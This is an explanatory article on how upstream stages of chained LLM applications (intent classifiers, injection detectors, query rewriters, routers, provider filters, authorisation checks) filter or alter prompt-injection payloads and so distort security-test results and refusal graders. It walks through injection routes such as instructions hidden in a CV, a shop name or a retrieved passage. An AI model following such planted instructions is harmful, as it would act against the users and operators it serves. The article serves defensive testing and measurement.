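# How upstream intent classifiers filter attack payloads in chained LLM applications, and how this distorts security tests

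## How a chained LLM application handles a request

A large language model (LLM) generates text that continues the text it is given. An LLM application is a product built around such a model, for instance a support assistant or a search helper. In the simplest kind, the user's message goes directly to the model, and the model's reply goes directly back to the user. Many commercial products are chained applications, in which several models and services process each request in sequence. One of these is the core model, the main language model that writes the answer or calls the tools. Every component that can pass on, change, reroute or stop a request is a stage, and all the stages together make up the stack. Stages before the core model are upstream of it, and stages after it are downstream.

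Security testers probe these applications by sending text meant to make them misbehave. An upstream stage may block or rewrite that text before it reaches the core model. Developers add many of these stages for reasons that have little to do with security.

### Why developers chain components

Developers chain model calls partly to improve accuracy. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents*, splitting a job into a fixed sequence of calls makes each call an easier task, but the reply takes longer. Sorting requests by kind also helps, because tuning a single prompt for one kind of request can make it worse at the others. A support desk, for example, can send refund requests to one prompt and set of tools and technical questions to another.

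Cost and speed favour a small model at the front. Its usual job is intent detection, which means mapping a user's message to an action, such as treating "what's my balance?" as a balance enquiry. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compares a small classifier with an LLM on this job. The classifier, a fine-tuned version of the 2019 language model RoBERTa running on local hardware, took a median of 2.4 milliseconds and added no cost per request. The LLM, Claude Haiku 4.5, took 981 milliseconds and cost $0.25 per thousand requests. The classifier was also more accurate on a narrow set of flight enquiries (95.9% against 84.1%), and the two roughly tied on a broad set of 150 intents. Speed is probably a better reason than cost to use the classifier, because most companies can easily afford the LLM's price, but it adds about a second to whatever time the core model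 takes.

A company also wants its assistant to stick to the company's business, and a classifier with a fixed list of purposes lets it reject requests that don't fit any of them. Small classifiers are not especially good at catching such requests. In the same experiments, RoBERTa caught 58.1% of them and the LLM caught 85.6%. However, the requests were ordinary off-topic questions, not attacks, and Rodrigues and Vas tested only one model of each kind.

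An application can also require a model to produce structured output, such as JSON, a text format of named fields and values. Ordinary code can then check the answer and pass it to a database or another model.

Not every application needs a chain of components. Anthropic advises that a single model call, with some retrieved documents and examples in the prompt, is usually enough. *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?* (2025) makes a similar argument about customer service: one large model may often be able to work out what the user wants and answer in a single step, although the evidence there is mixed. A tester therefore cannot tell from a chat window whether the application uses one model or six components.

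### What each kind of stage does

An intent classifier assigns each request to one of a fixed set of purposes and rejects requests that fit none of them. Developers build these classifiers in different ways. *Spyre-Accelerated Retrieval-Augmented Generation on IBM LinuxONE* (Bokkasam and D, 2026) describes a design for IBM servers that uses a trained classifier with roughly 60 million parameters, far fewer than a typical LLM has. The classifier returns a label and a confidence score. If the score exceeds a threshold, 0.85 by default, the request moves on with its label attached. Otherwise, the application either asks the user to rephrase the request or rewrites it automatically and tries again. In this design, some requests should never reach an LLM. A question about an account balance, for example, should go to the bank's transaction system.

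*KumbhDoot* (2026), an architecture for public-service assistants at mass gatherings, does the same job by looking for the nearest example. The system holds about 520 sample queries in English, Hindi and Marathi, each with one of 26 intents, and stores every sample as a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. For a new query $q$ with vector $\phi(q)$, it computes

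$$\hat{i} = \underset{i}{\arg\max}\ \langle \phi(q), \mathbf{e}_i \rangle$$

where $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the vector of the $i$-th sample and the angle brackets stand for the inner product, which serves as the measure of similarity. The query takes over the intent of the closest sample. Something is always closest, so this step by itself gives an intent even to a query about nothing the assistant covers. Turning such a query away takes a cut-off on the similarity score, or an intent reserved for off-topic requests.

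An injection detector is also a classifier, but developers train it to recognise attack text rather than to sort requests by purpose. It is easy to confuse with an intent classifier from outside because either can lead to a refusal. Bokkasam and D's design separates them. A validation service looks for attack patterns, enforces a length limit and masks account numbers before the query goes to the intent classifier.

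A query rewriter, usually a small language model, makes the user's message clearer. It may replace "it" with the thing the user mentioned earlier in the conversation, or add details that the next stage needs. A router sends the request to the part of the application that should handle it. Often the intent classifier's label determines the route, and the classifier and router are a single component. The core model then processes the text it receives, often along with documents that the application has retrieved.

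Tools are functions in other software that the core model can call, such as a transaction lookup. A back-end service behind each tool carries out the action or rejects it. Finally, an output filter screens the reply. Bokkasam and D's filter checks the claims in the answer against the retrieved documents and looks for personal data and content policy violations.

Real applications arrange these parts in different ways. According to VentureBeat's *Wells Fargo's AI assistant just crossed 245 million interactions*, the bank's assistant, Fargo, first uses a small model to help strip personal data from the customer's words, then calls Google's Flash 2.0 only to extract the intent and details such as the type of account. The bank's own systems do the rest. "We're the filters in front and behind," the bank's chief information officer said. In that account, the large model acts as an intent classifier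 and does not write replies, so a tester who assumed Fargo was an ordinary chatbot would be mistaken.

### A documented chain: the Workout Planner

Companies seldom publish their stacks in detail, but the security company WithSecure has published a small one for demonstration, the Workout Planner. In *Multi-Chain Prompt Injection Attacks*, Capitella describes it as representative of applications he had seen in penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems). The planner calls GPT-4o four times for each training plan.

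The user asks for a plan, such as one for building muscle in three sessions a week with none on Mondays. In the enrichment step, the model rewrites this into a fuller request that mentions exercises, sets, repetitions and duration. The routing step then picks the part of the application that should handle the enriched request, in this case plan generation. There the model must produce JSON in a fixed layout that contains only whole numbers, which identify exercises in a database and give the counts of sets and repetitions. The layout has no free-text field, so code can check the result and reject it if it doesn't match the expected form. In the summary step, the model turns the JSON into a readable description for the user.

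Each model call after the first works on the output of the call before it. The router receives the enriched request rather than the user's own words, and the summary step receives the JSON and a stored user profile. Which of the four calls counts as the core model is a matter of judgement, because plan generation performs the main task but the summary step writes the answer.

### Payloads, injections and success rates

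A payload is the text or data that a tester or attacker submits to make an LLM application do something its owner forbids. The most discussed technique is prompt injection, in which the input makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because developers put their own instructions and outside text into the same prompt. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that an LLM has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. It only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. He suspects that nobody will ever fix this completely, so he wants ordinary code, with no LLM in it, to limit what the application can do. In a chained application, much of that code belongs in the back-end service.

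Prompt injection is direct if the user types it and indirect if it arrives in a document, an email or a tool result. In David C's example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV so that the recruiter's screening software approves the application. The recruiter is both the user and the victim. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes the two types by whether the attacker controls the queries or the resources that the model takes in while it runs.

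A jailbreak, in the same taxonomy, is a direct attack meant to get around restrictions on a model's output, such as refusals of certain requests. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, published by the security non-profit OWASP, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The point of entry matters more here than these overlapping labels, because a typed payload has to get through the upstream stages, while a payload in a tool result may bypass them.

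Testers usually sum up their results as an attack success rate, which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define as the fraction of attacks judged successful. With one attempt for each of $n$ payloads, and in their notation, that comes to

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(P_i;\phi);\,P_i\big)$$

Here $P_i$ is a payload and $L$ is the target system, which returns a response. $\phi$, which is unrelated to the vectors above, stands for the system's settings, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). $J$ is the judge, which gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The judge can be a person, a keyword search or another LLM, and it can be wrong. If the tester sends payloads through the application's normal entrance, $L$ is the whole stack, so the rate measures the whole stack.

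How much testers can find out about $L$ depends on their access. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's weights (the numbers set by training), and black-box when the attacker knows almost nothing about it. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. A black-box tester of a chained application can only send messages and read the final replies. A tester who has a diagram of the stack and the logs of every stage, but not the weights of a core model that the company rents from a supplier, has gray-box access. Many in-house testers are probably in this position.

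### A bank's support assistant

The following example is invented, down to the amounts of money. A bank offers its customers a support assistant inside its app. The stack has five stages:

1. An intent classifier with a list of twelve purposes, among them card payments, transfers and lost cards. It turns away any message that fits none of them.
2. A query rewriter, a small language model that turns the message into one clear request and adds context from the session.
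3. The core model, which has tools for looking up transactions and for opening a dispute over a payment.
4. A back-end service that authorises actions. It is ordinary code and checks who has signed in, whose account it is and how much money is at stake.
5. An output filter, which screens the reply for personal data and for statements that the bank does not allow.

A customer signs in and writes "my card was charged twice". The intent classifier labels the message as a card payment, with a high score, and passes it on. The query rewriter finds in the session data that the customer has a single debit card, and produces a request such as "The customer reports a duplicate charge on their debit card. Check recent transactions and explain how to get the money back." From then on, the core model works with that request instead of the customer's message.

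The core model calls the transaction lookup. The back-end service confirms that the card belongs to the signed-in customer and returns a list with two charges of £38.20 from the same shop, one minute apart. The core model then calls the dispute tool for the second charge. At the authorisation stage, the code checks that the amount is below the limit for automatic disputes and that no dispute is already open. It then creates the case and returns a reference number. The core model writes a reply that includes the reference number and the full card number. The output filter cuts the card number to its last four digits before the reply goes out.

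The customer sees a reply of two or three sentences, but not the label, the rewritten request or the tool calls. The customer also can't see that one piece of text bypassed the intent classifier and the query rewriter. The shop chose the name that appears on the transaction list, and the back-end service sent that name to the core model.

Suppose a tester types a batch of attacks into the same chat window, and the assistant rejects all of them. The tester reports that the core model is safe, even though it may not have received any of the attacks.

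## Where a payload can stop, and what the tester sees

The bank's tester saw only rejections in the chat window, where attacks that fail at different stages can produce the same apology. One payload may have stopped at the intent classifier, while another may have reached the core model, which then called a tool for the wrong account and got an error from the back-end service. Each stage's logs would show how far each attack got.

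### The intent classifier

An intent classifier takes the user's message and computes a raw score $z_i$ for each of the $K$ intents on its list. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

*Using Meta-Knowledge Mined from Identifiers to Improve Intent Recognition in Neuro-Symbolic Algorithms* (2020) gives the usual rule for rejecting a request. Developers use a validation set (labelled examples kept out of training) to choose a threshold $\theta$. If the highest score is below $\theta$, the classifier returns no intent.

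Suppose the bank's threshold is 0.60, and the tester's message mentions a card and a transfer but asks for another customer's account details. The raw scores are 2.0 for card payments, 1.2 for transfers, 0.6 for lost cards and −0.5 for each of the other nine intents. The exponentials of all twelve scores add to 17.99, so card payments gets $e^{2.0}/17.99 = 0.41$. Transfers gets 0.18 and lost cards 0.10. Since 0.41 is below 0.60, the application sends a canned reply, such as "Sorry, I can only help with questions about your accounts and cards." A good log would record the best intent, its score, the threshold and which canned reply was sent. It would have no entry for the query rewriter or the core model, because neither ran.

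A different threshold could have let the message through. The default in Dialogflow CX, Google's platform for building chat assistants, is 0.3, so a score of 0.41 would count as a match there. Bokkasam and D's default of 0.85 would reject it. The defaults don't show which product is stricter, because two classifiers can give quite different scores to the same message.

Softmax scores can also mislead on off-topic requests. Adding the same constant to every $z_i$ leaves every $p_i$ unchanged, so the scores only measure how far the best intent is ahead of the others. A message with two legitimate questions may get a low score because two intents share the total, while an off-topic message may get a high one because a single intent fits slightly less badly than the rest. *DROID* (2025), a method for detecting out-of-scope requests, describes such confidence scores as brittle and sensitive to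 calibration, meaning how well a score matches the real chance of being right.

Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, measured how often classifiers miss off-topic requests. They collected 23,700 short queries, most of which belonged to one of 150 intents. With a threshold on its scores, the language model BERT found the right intent for 96.2% of the queries that had one, but it caught only 52.3% of the off-topic queries. The best result for any method was 66.0%, from a classifier trained with off-topic examples as an extra intent. These are old models, but the RoBERTa classifier that Rodrigues and Vas tested caught a similar share. These figures don't measure what share of attack payloads an intent classifier will stop, but they do suggest that a good deal of unrelated text gets through.

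Some applications compare the message with example requests instead, as KumbhDoot does. A common measure is the cosine similarity between the message's vector $A$ and an example's vector $B$, for which Aurelio, a company that makes routing software, gives the standard formula:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{A\cdot B}{\lVert A\rVert\,\lVert B\rVert}$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors, not a threshold. API7 sells gateways for model traffic. Its router turns the latest user message into a vector and scores it against every example. It keeps the best score for each route, then selects the highest-scoring route that clears the threshold set for that route. Unlike softmax scores, the similarities don't have to add up to one, so a message can score low against every example. If no route clears its threshold, API7's router sends the message to a default model, whereas the bank's assistant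 would send the canned reply.

The tester may not be able to tell why the classifier found no match. According to Google, Dialogflow CX considers only the intents available at the current point in the conversation, so the same message can match on one turn and fail on another. A sample log from Cyara, a chatbot-testing company, shows an off-topic question as a "no-match" event with an empty list of alternative intents. Google's *Intent matching* explains that another edition of Dialogflow instead matches an unrecognized message to a special fallback intent. Anyone who counts matched intents in those logs has to exclude the fallback intent, or rejected payloads will look as if they had got through.

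### Incidental filters and security controls

An intent classifier is built to sort requests, so its training data usually contains no attacks, and developers may choose its threshold without them too. *DROID*, for instance, tunes its threshold using only supported requests. Such a classifier stops a payload because the payload's topic or wording is unlike the requests on its list. A payload about poetry would probably get the bank's canned reply, while one about a disputed card payment might score 0.80 and go straight to the next stage, even if following it would harm the bank far more.

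The intent classifier is therefore an incidental filter, a stage that stops some attacks as a side effect of another job. A security control is a stage that its owner maintains in order to stop attacks. One practical way to tell them apart is by how the owner responds when an attack gets through. The owner of a security control would treat that as a fault and try to fix it. The product team that runs an intent classifier might not notice, because the message had a valid label and the classifier worked as intended. The same team may later widen the list of intents to serve more customers, without anyone considering it a change to the bank's defences.

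Incidental filters can still be useful, because an attack that never reaches the core model does no harm on that occasion. But the bank has not measured how often its classifier stops attacks, and it has no guarantee that the rate will stay the same.

### The injection detector

The bank's stack has no injection detector, but many applications put one first. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the detector scores each input, blocks it from reaching the core model if the score is above a threshold, and otherwise forwards it unchanged.

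Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless inputs (false positives). *PromptShield* (2025) reports that PromptGuard, a small detector from Meta, caught 22.8% of attacks and blocked about 3% of harmless inputs at its default threshold of 0.5. When the threshold was raised so that PromptGuard blocked at most 1% of harmless inputs, it caught only 12.8% of attacks. At a 3% false-positive rate, a bank that receives 100,000 harmless messages a day would block 3,000 of them.

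Detectors have improved since then, but their results depend heavily on the kind of text. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen of them on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses tools for tasks such as banking and travel. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best detector, Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% of the injected tool results, the larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4%, and PIGuard caught 2.1%. But on BIPIA, a benchmark of injected emails, tables and code, PIGuard caught 95.1% and Horizon-Labs 37.7%. Liu attributes the difference mostly to whether the text has the same form as the detector's training examples. The attacks were fixed in advance, so Liu treats the detection rates as upper limits on performance against an attacker who adapts to the detectors.

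False positives vary just as much. Liu also ran the tools without any attack and checked which results the detectors flagged. At its default setting, the widely used detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of these harmless results. Because an agent needs several tool results to finish a task, that would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. Horizon-Labs flagged none of the results. PIGuard gave its highest score, 1.00, to a message that only confirmed a password change.

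Long documents multiply false positives in a similar way. A detector that can read only a short passage at a time scans a document in windows, and the application blocks the document if any window raises an alarm. If each window has a false-positive rate $p$ and the windows are independent, a harmless document of $N$ windows has a probability of

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

of being blocked. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) works through a 2,000-word document scanned in 402 windows. With $p = 0.01$, the probability is about 98%. To keep it at 1% for the whole document, the rate per window would have to be about 0.000025. A developer who wants the product to accept long documents will therefore set a much higher threshold than one who screens single chat messages, and the same payload may pass in one product and stop in the other.

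A single quality score for a detector doesn't show this choice. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) separates the ability to rank attacks above harmless prompts from the ability to make acceptable allow-or-block decisions at a low false-positive rate. A detector can rank prompts well and still block too many harmless ones to be deployed. Shire and Kim found that a detector with an F1 score above 0.98 blocked about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related subjects. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. They also tried every threshold for the three detectors they had trained, and none gave both an F1 score of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 10% on those prompts. Shire and Kim chose the prompts to be difficult, so ordinary customers would see far fewer false alarms, but a security team's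 own messages may closely resemble these prompts.

Detectors can also react to single words. *InjecGuard* (2024) shows that two well-known detectors flagged a harmless sentence because it contained the word "ignore". In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026), inserting one such trigger word raised refusals of harmless requests by 40–50%, while comparable ordinary words did not. So detectors differ from the intent classifier more in purpose than in understanding. Both can stop a payload because of its wording, but developers chose the detector's training examples with attacks in mind, and its owner can measure how many attacks it catches.

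An application may show the same canned message for a detector's block and an out-of-scope request, but the logs can show which one occurred. In the pipeline described in *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline* (Rao, Singh and colleagues, 2025), every stage returns an allow-or-block decision and can add details such as a confidence score. One stage compares the prompt's vector with those of known attacks and can report the closest match. Another looks for fixed patterns and logs the names of the rules that matched. A team can use such records to see which detector blocked a payload and roughly why.

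### The query rewriter

The query rewriter can remove an attack without rejecting anything. Suppose the tester writes to the bank about a duplicate charge and adds an instruction that the bank forbids. The rewriter may keep the part about the charge and drop the instruction, just as it would drop a customer's remarks about the weather. The core model then answers helpfully about the charge. The tester sees an ordinary reply and may conclude that the core model read the instruction and ignored it.

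Capitella recorded a similar case in the Workout Planner. The enrichment step dropped most of a payload and rewrote the rest as a request for fitness ideas. The routing step then sent that request to the "not_supported" branch. The user saw a message that the request was unsupported, and the later models never received the injected instruction.

In another of Capitella's tests, the model in the enrichment step did follow the payload's instructions and produced the forbidden content, but it left out the JSON field that the next step needed. The parser failed, the chain stopped, and the application showed an error, so from the outside the attack seemed to have failed.

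In both cases, the evidence is the rewriter's input and output. A reader can check whether the instruction survived if the log contains the original message and the rewritten request. With only the rewritten request, the log won't show a payload that the rewriter removed. Partial changes are harder to judge, because a rewriter may keep the instruction but remove the detail that made it dangerous. Someone then has to decide whether it still counts as the tester's payload.

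### The router and fallback models

If a payload fits none of the router's branches, the application may return a fixed message, as the Workout Planner did. Other applications send the payload to a default model. LiteLLM, a gateway that gives developers one interface to many models, has a setting for choosing this model. Companies often choose a general and fairly cheap one. Because attack text is unusual, a large share of a tester's payloads may go to the default model, while ordinary customers mostly use the others.

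Model providers also reroute requests. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, introduced in 2026, as its first model with high cybersecurity capability. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors look for suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cybersecurity work. At first, many of these checks applied to whole accounts rather than single requests, so a tester who had triggered them could get the weaker model for harmless requests too. Testers could see in the request logs which model had answered. Only a test version of the command-line program displayed a notice of the rerouting at first, and OpenAI promised notices in its other programs within days.

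Anthropic does something similar with its Claude models. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that a request to Claude Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 may fall back to the older Opus 4.8 if a classifier flags it as risky cybersecurity work, such as penetration testing. Some biology requests fall back from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning rather than sending them to another model. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so a planted document can trigger the switch even if the user typed nothing unusual. In Anthropic's own apps, the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. The conversation then stays with the weaker model unless the user switches back.

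Developers who use Claude through Anthropic's API must enable fallback themselves, and whether their customers see a notice depends on what they build. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how fallback appears in the response. The `model` field names the model that answered, a marker in the content shows where one model took over from another, and `usage.iterations` lists each attempt. After a switch, the API usually sends later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those responses don't contain the marker, because no model declined the request. If a tester runs a ten-turn attack and triggers a classifier on the second turn, the fallback model may therefore answer the remaining eight turns, and a search of the logs for the marker would find only the first switch.

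Testing software can record all this automatically. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), records which model the tester requested, which one answered, and how many fallbacks occurred in each test case, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*. A tester with a home-made script has to save the same fields, because the script's settings only show which model the tester requested.

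### Retrieval and tool results

Indirect payloads instead reach the core model through document search, which many applications use to add relevant passages to its prompt. The search typically turns the query into a vector, ranks stored passages by similarity and returns the top few. If it returns five passages and the tester's planted passage ranks ninth, the core model never receives the payload. The user gets a normal answer based on the five returned passages.

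Ranking is only one possible reason why the application doesn't retrieve a planted passage. The document may not be in the index yet, or the signed-in user may lack permission to read it. The software may also have split the document so that the instruction is in one passage and the text that matches the query is in another. If the application searches with the rewritten query, the tester's choice of words may have little influence on the result. A log that lists the identifiers of the retrieved passages shows whether the planted passage was among them.

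The bank's assistant has no document search, but its transaction lookup can also keep a payload from reaching the core model. Suppose a tester controls a shop's name and hides a payload in it. If the lookup returns only the last thirty days of transactions and the test purchase is six weeks old, the core model gets a list without that shop. The tester sees the assistant work normally but learns nothing about how the core model handles a hostile shop name.

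Even if a tool returns the planted text, an injection detector may stop it from reaching the agent. In the set-up Liu studied, a detector screens every tool result before the agent reads it. If it flags one, the application either removes that result or stops the task and asks a person. The tester sees an incomplete answer or an unfinished task, which a broken tool could also have caused.

### The model provider's content filter

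A company that rents its core model usually also gets the provider's filters, even if they are missing from its own diagram of the stack. Microsoft, for example, applies several filters by default to the OpenAI models it hosts on Azure. One detects prompt injection by users, and the others detect categories of harm such as violence and self-harm.

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes two outcomes that are easy to tell apart in a log. If the filter blocks the prompt, the service returns an HTTP 400 error with the code `content_filter`, and the core model gives no answer. If the filter blocks the answer, the request counts as successful (HTTP 200), but the reason given for stopping is `content_filter`. The core model did write something, but the application usually receives none of it. With streaming, where text arrives piece by piece, the user may see the beginning of the answer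 before it breaks off. The application's developer decides what the user sees after a block, and could show the same generic apology in both cases.

If the filter is down or too slow, Microsoft completes the request without it and adds an error message to the filter results. The same payload could therefore get an HTTP 400 error in the morning and reach the core model in the afternoon, even if neither the bank nor the tester changed anything.

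Anthropic's newer models report a classifier's block as a normal response with the stop reason "refusal", but the model's own refusals can carry the same stop reason. Anthropic tells developers to check a separate field, which names the category of the classifier that blocked the request. If the field is empty, a classifier may still have blocked the request, since some classifier blocks belong to no named category. A classifier can also interrupt the model's answer, in which case the partial output shows that the model had at least started to comply or refuse.

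Automated tests can obscure this distinction. By default, Inspect scores a classifier's refusal like any other output. The score is typically zero, which UK AISI describes as indistinguishable from a genuine failure at the task. In a test of attacks, that zero would look as if the core model had resisted the payload. Inspect has an option to report an error instead, with the model's name and the refusal category.

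Provider filters are security controls that enforce the provider's rules. A payload containing a request for malware may trigger one immediately. The bank is probably more worried about disputes and account details, and a provider has no list of the bank's rules to check requests against.

### After the core model

Even if the core model follows a payload, the attack may fail because a downstream stage stops the result. The simplest case is schema validation, in which ordinary code rejects any answer that isn't in a fixed format. In the Workout Planner, the plan must consist of whole numbers in named fields. If a payload makes the model write a paragraph of text instead, the code discards it and the user sees an error or a second attempt. Developers add validation mainly to keep the next component from crashing, but Capitella also counts it as a defence, and it is a fairly strong one when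 the format is this narrow. The only record of how the model responded to the payload is its raw output, saved before validation.

Back-end authorisation hides a payload's success in a different way. Suppose a payload gets the bank's core model to call a tool with another customer's account number to look up their transactions. The back-end service finds that the account doesn't belong to the signed-in customer and returns an error. The core model then replies, "I'm sorry, I can't access that account." This looks like a refusal by the model, but the log contains a tool call with the wrong account number, followed by a denial from the service. The bank's most important control blocked the request after the core model had failed to resist the payload.

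If the payload makes the model open a dispute on the customer's own card for an amount below the limit, the request passes every check in the authorisation service, even though the customer never asked for the dispute.

Output filters act last, and some hide only part of the reply. A tester who tries to get a full card number from the bank's assistant sees only the last four digits and can't know whether the model wrote all sixteen. Other filters withhold the whole reply. The output scanner in Rao and colleagues' pipeline passes each answer through two classifiers and replaces it with a warning if either one flags it. The first classifier looks for text in which the model refuses or hesitates, and the second looks for bias. A warning may therefore mean that the core model refused the payload, though most testers would guess that it complied. The tester can tell which happened only by reading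 the unfiltered reply.

### Symptoms and log evidence

The table lists the stages roughly in the order a request passes through them. It includes a refusal by the core model for comparison.

| Stage | What the tester sees | What the log shows | Was the core model tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent classifier | Out-of-scope reply or a request to rephrase | Best score below the threshold, no call to the core model | No |
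| Injection detector on the user's message | Refusal, often the same canned reply | Detector score or name of the matching rule, no call to the core model | No |
| Query rewriter | Helpful answer to a harmless request | Instruction present before rewriting and missing after it | No, it received a different text |
| Query rewriter obeys the payload | Generic error | Forbidden content in the rewriter's output, then a parsing error | No, but another model was |
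| Router, unsupported branch | "Not supported" message | Name of the branch, no call to the core model | No |
| Router or provider, fallback model | Ordinary answer or refusal, sometimes with a notice | Answering model differs from the requested one | No, but another model was |
| Retrieval or tool lookup | Ordinary answer | Planted text missing from the results | No |
| Injection detector on a tool result | Incomplete answer or unfinished task | Alarm on the tool result | No, the payload did not arrive |
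| Provider's filter on the prompt | Error or canned reply | On Azure, HTTP 400 with the code `content_filter` | No |
| Core model refuses | Refusal in the model's own words | Complete payload in the prompt, refusal in the raw output | Yes |
| Provider's filter on the answer | Missing or broken-off answer | On Azure, HTTP 200 with `content_filter` as the reason for stopping | Yes, but its answer may be lost |
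| Schema validation | Error or a second attempt | Raw output in the wrong format | Yes, and it may have obeyed |
| Back-end authorisation | Apology or failed action | Forbidden tool call, then a denial | Yes, and it obeyed |
| Output filter | Warning or edited reply | Raw reply differs from the one sent | Yes, and it may have obeyed or refused |

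## What a failed attack shows about the core model

A failed attack is evidence about the core model only if the core model received it and the tester can find out what the model did next. Often the tester can't tell either from the reply in the chat window. Suppose the tester asks the bank's assistant to dispute a payment on a stranger's card, and the assistant answers, "Sorry, I can't help with that." An upstream stage may have stopped or altered the payload, a fallback model may have answered, or the core model may have refused. The core model may also have called the dispute tool, only for the back-end service to deny the call.

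The result counts in the core model's favour only if the model received the complete payload and refused it. If the model replied with the same polite sentence but called the dispute tool, the result is evidence against it. In the other cases, the tester learns nothing about how the core model handles the payload.

A model may also fail to follow a payload because it can't process the text. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which participants sent attacks to a simulated email assistant. One of the defences, spotlighting, replaces the spaces in outside text with a random string and tells the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way. Almost every attack failed when this defence was used with the open-weight model Phi-3 and long inputs. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that Phi-3 may have been unable to process the formatting.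 A tester can check for this by sending harmless requests through the same set-up. If the model can't summarise an ordinary email either, its failure to obey a hostile one isn't evidence that it resists attacks.

The Workout Planner's parsing error, which made a successful attack look like a malfunction, came from a demonstration, but Capitella reports the same pattern in WithSecure's penetration tests. He gives no figures for how often it happens. He blames the usual testing methods, including scanners such as garak and Giskard, which rest on the assumption that one model reads the prompt and that its reply shows whether the attack worked. Parsing errors may even be more likely when an attack works well, because a model that stops following its developer's instructions may also stop following the one to write JSON.

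### How automated graders record a failure

A tester who sends a thousand payloads will probably leave most of the replies to an automated grader. Many graders search for refusal phrases. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) prints one such list, which follows earlier work by Zou and colleagues. A reply that contains any phrase on the list counts as a refusal, and so as a failed attack. The list contains "I cannot" and "I'm sorry", but also "Sorry", "Hello!", "never" and "is not". Since the bank's canned reply starts with "Sorry", this grader would count every rejection by the intent classifier as a refusal. It would also count a reply that confirms a forbidden dispute as a refusal if the reply adds that the refund "is not" immediate.

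Commercial tools can produce similar errors. The security company F5 sells a red-teaming product that first checks each reply for refusal phrases and looks for a vulnerability only if it finds none. According to F5's documentation, a refusal means that the model "actively declined the prompt". Customers can add their own refusal phrases. If the bank added its out-of-scope message, the product would attribute the intent classifier's rejections to the model.

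Some graders define refusal broadly on purpose. Arize's *Refusal* describes an evaluator that groups safety refusals with redirections and statements that a question is out of scope. The pattern-matching check in Future AGI's *Is Refusal* also counts empty text, so if a test script saves an empty string whenever a request times out, the check will record the timeout as a refusal. Both tools correctly measure whether the user got an answer, but a report is mistaken if it concludes from a refusal alone that the core model resisted the attack.

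PyRIT, an open-source red-teaming toolkit from Microsoft, includes a scorer that returns "true" for a refusal. If a content filter has blocked the whole response, the scorer returns "true" without using an LLM to evaluate it. Microsoft describes the block as a reliable sign of refusal. This is reasonable for testing whether the user received forbidden content, but it can mislead badly as a measure of the core model, which may never have run or may have complied.

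Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, identify this as a general bias in red-teaming software. They found in their own evaluation of PyRIT that it records attempts a scorer cannot evaluate as failed attacks. Such attempts include errors, blocked responses and answers that hedge while partly complying. Suppose a scorer normally detects a share $\eta$ of the genuine successes, but a share $u_1$ of them arrive in a form that it can't evaluate. The share it reports is then

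$$\eta\,(1-u_1)$$

For example, a scorer that would normally catch 90% of successes catches only 60% if it can't evaluate a third of them.

Noumi and colleagues expect successful attacks to be impossible to score more often than failed ones, because a provider's filter is most likely to block or cut off an answer when the attack is working. They don't measure this, and it seems more plausible for filters that come after the core model than for those that come before it. When an intent classifier blocks 900 payloads, the core model never reads them, so nobody knows how many would have worked. The remedy in both cases is to give graders the third verdict that Noumi and colleagues propose, "unscoreable", in addition to "confirmed" and "rejected".

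One benchmark from the software company DataRobot partly follows this practice. If a content filter blocks the request to the LLM judge, the benchmark marks the case as inconclusive instead of giving it a zero. However, the judge gives full marks to any answer that is a refusal or harmless. A helpful reply about a duplicate charge would get full marks even if the query rewriter had removed the attack before it reached the core model.

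Graders also report successes that never happened. Noumi and colleagues describe a run in which most of the many apparent jailbreaks were refusals that quoted the forbidden phrase. Filters worsen this problem by making real successes rare. If two of a thousand attacks succeed and the grader wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will report about ten false successes along with the real ones. A team can easily check those dozen replies, but it is much less likely to go through the other 988 to look for attacks that the core model obeyed.

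### A test that never reaches the fault

Software testers had this problem long before LLMs. They distinguish a fault, which is a defect in the program, from a failure, which is the wrong behaviour it causes. A fault can stay in a program for years without causing a failure that anyone notices. Johnson-Matthews (2024), in *Model-driven Test Design*, a university lecture, gives four conditions that a test must meet before the tester can observe a failure:

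1. Reachability: the test reaches the part of the program that contains the fault.
2. Infection: the program's state becomes incorrect.
3. Propagation: the incorrect state makes some output or final state incorrect.
4. Revealability: the tester observes part of what is incorrect.

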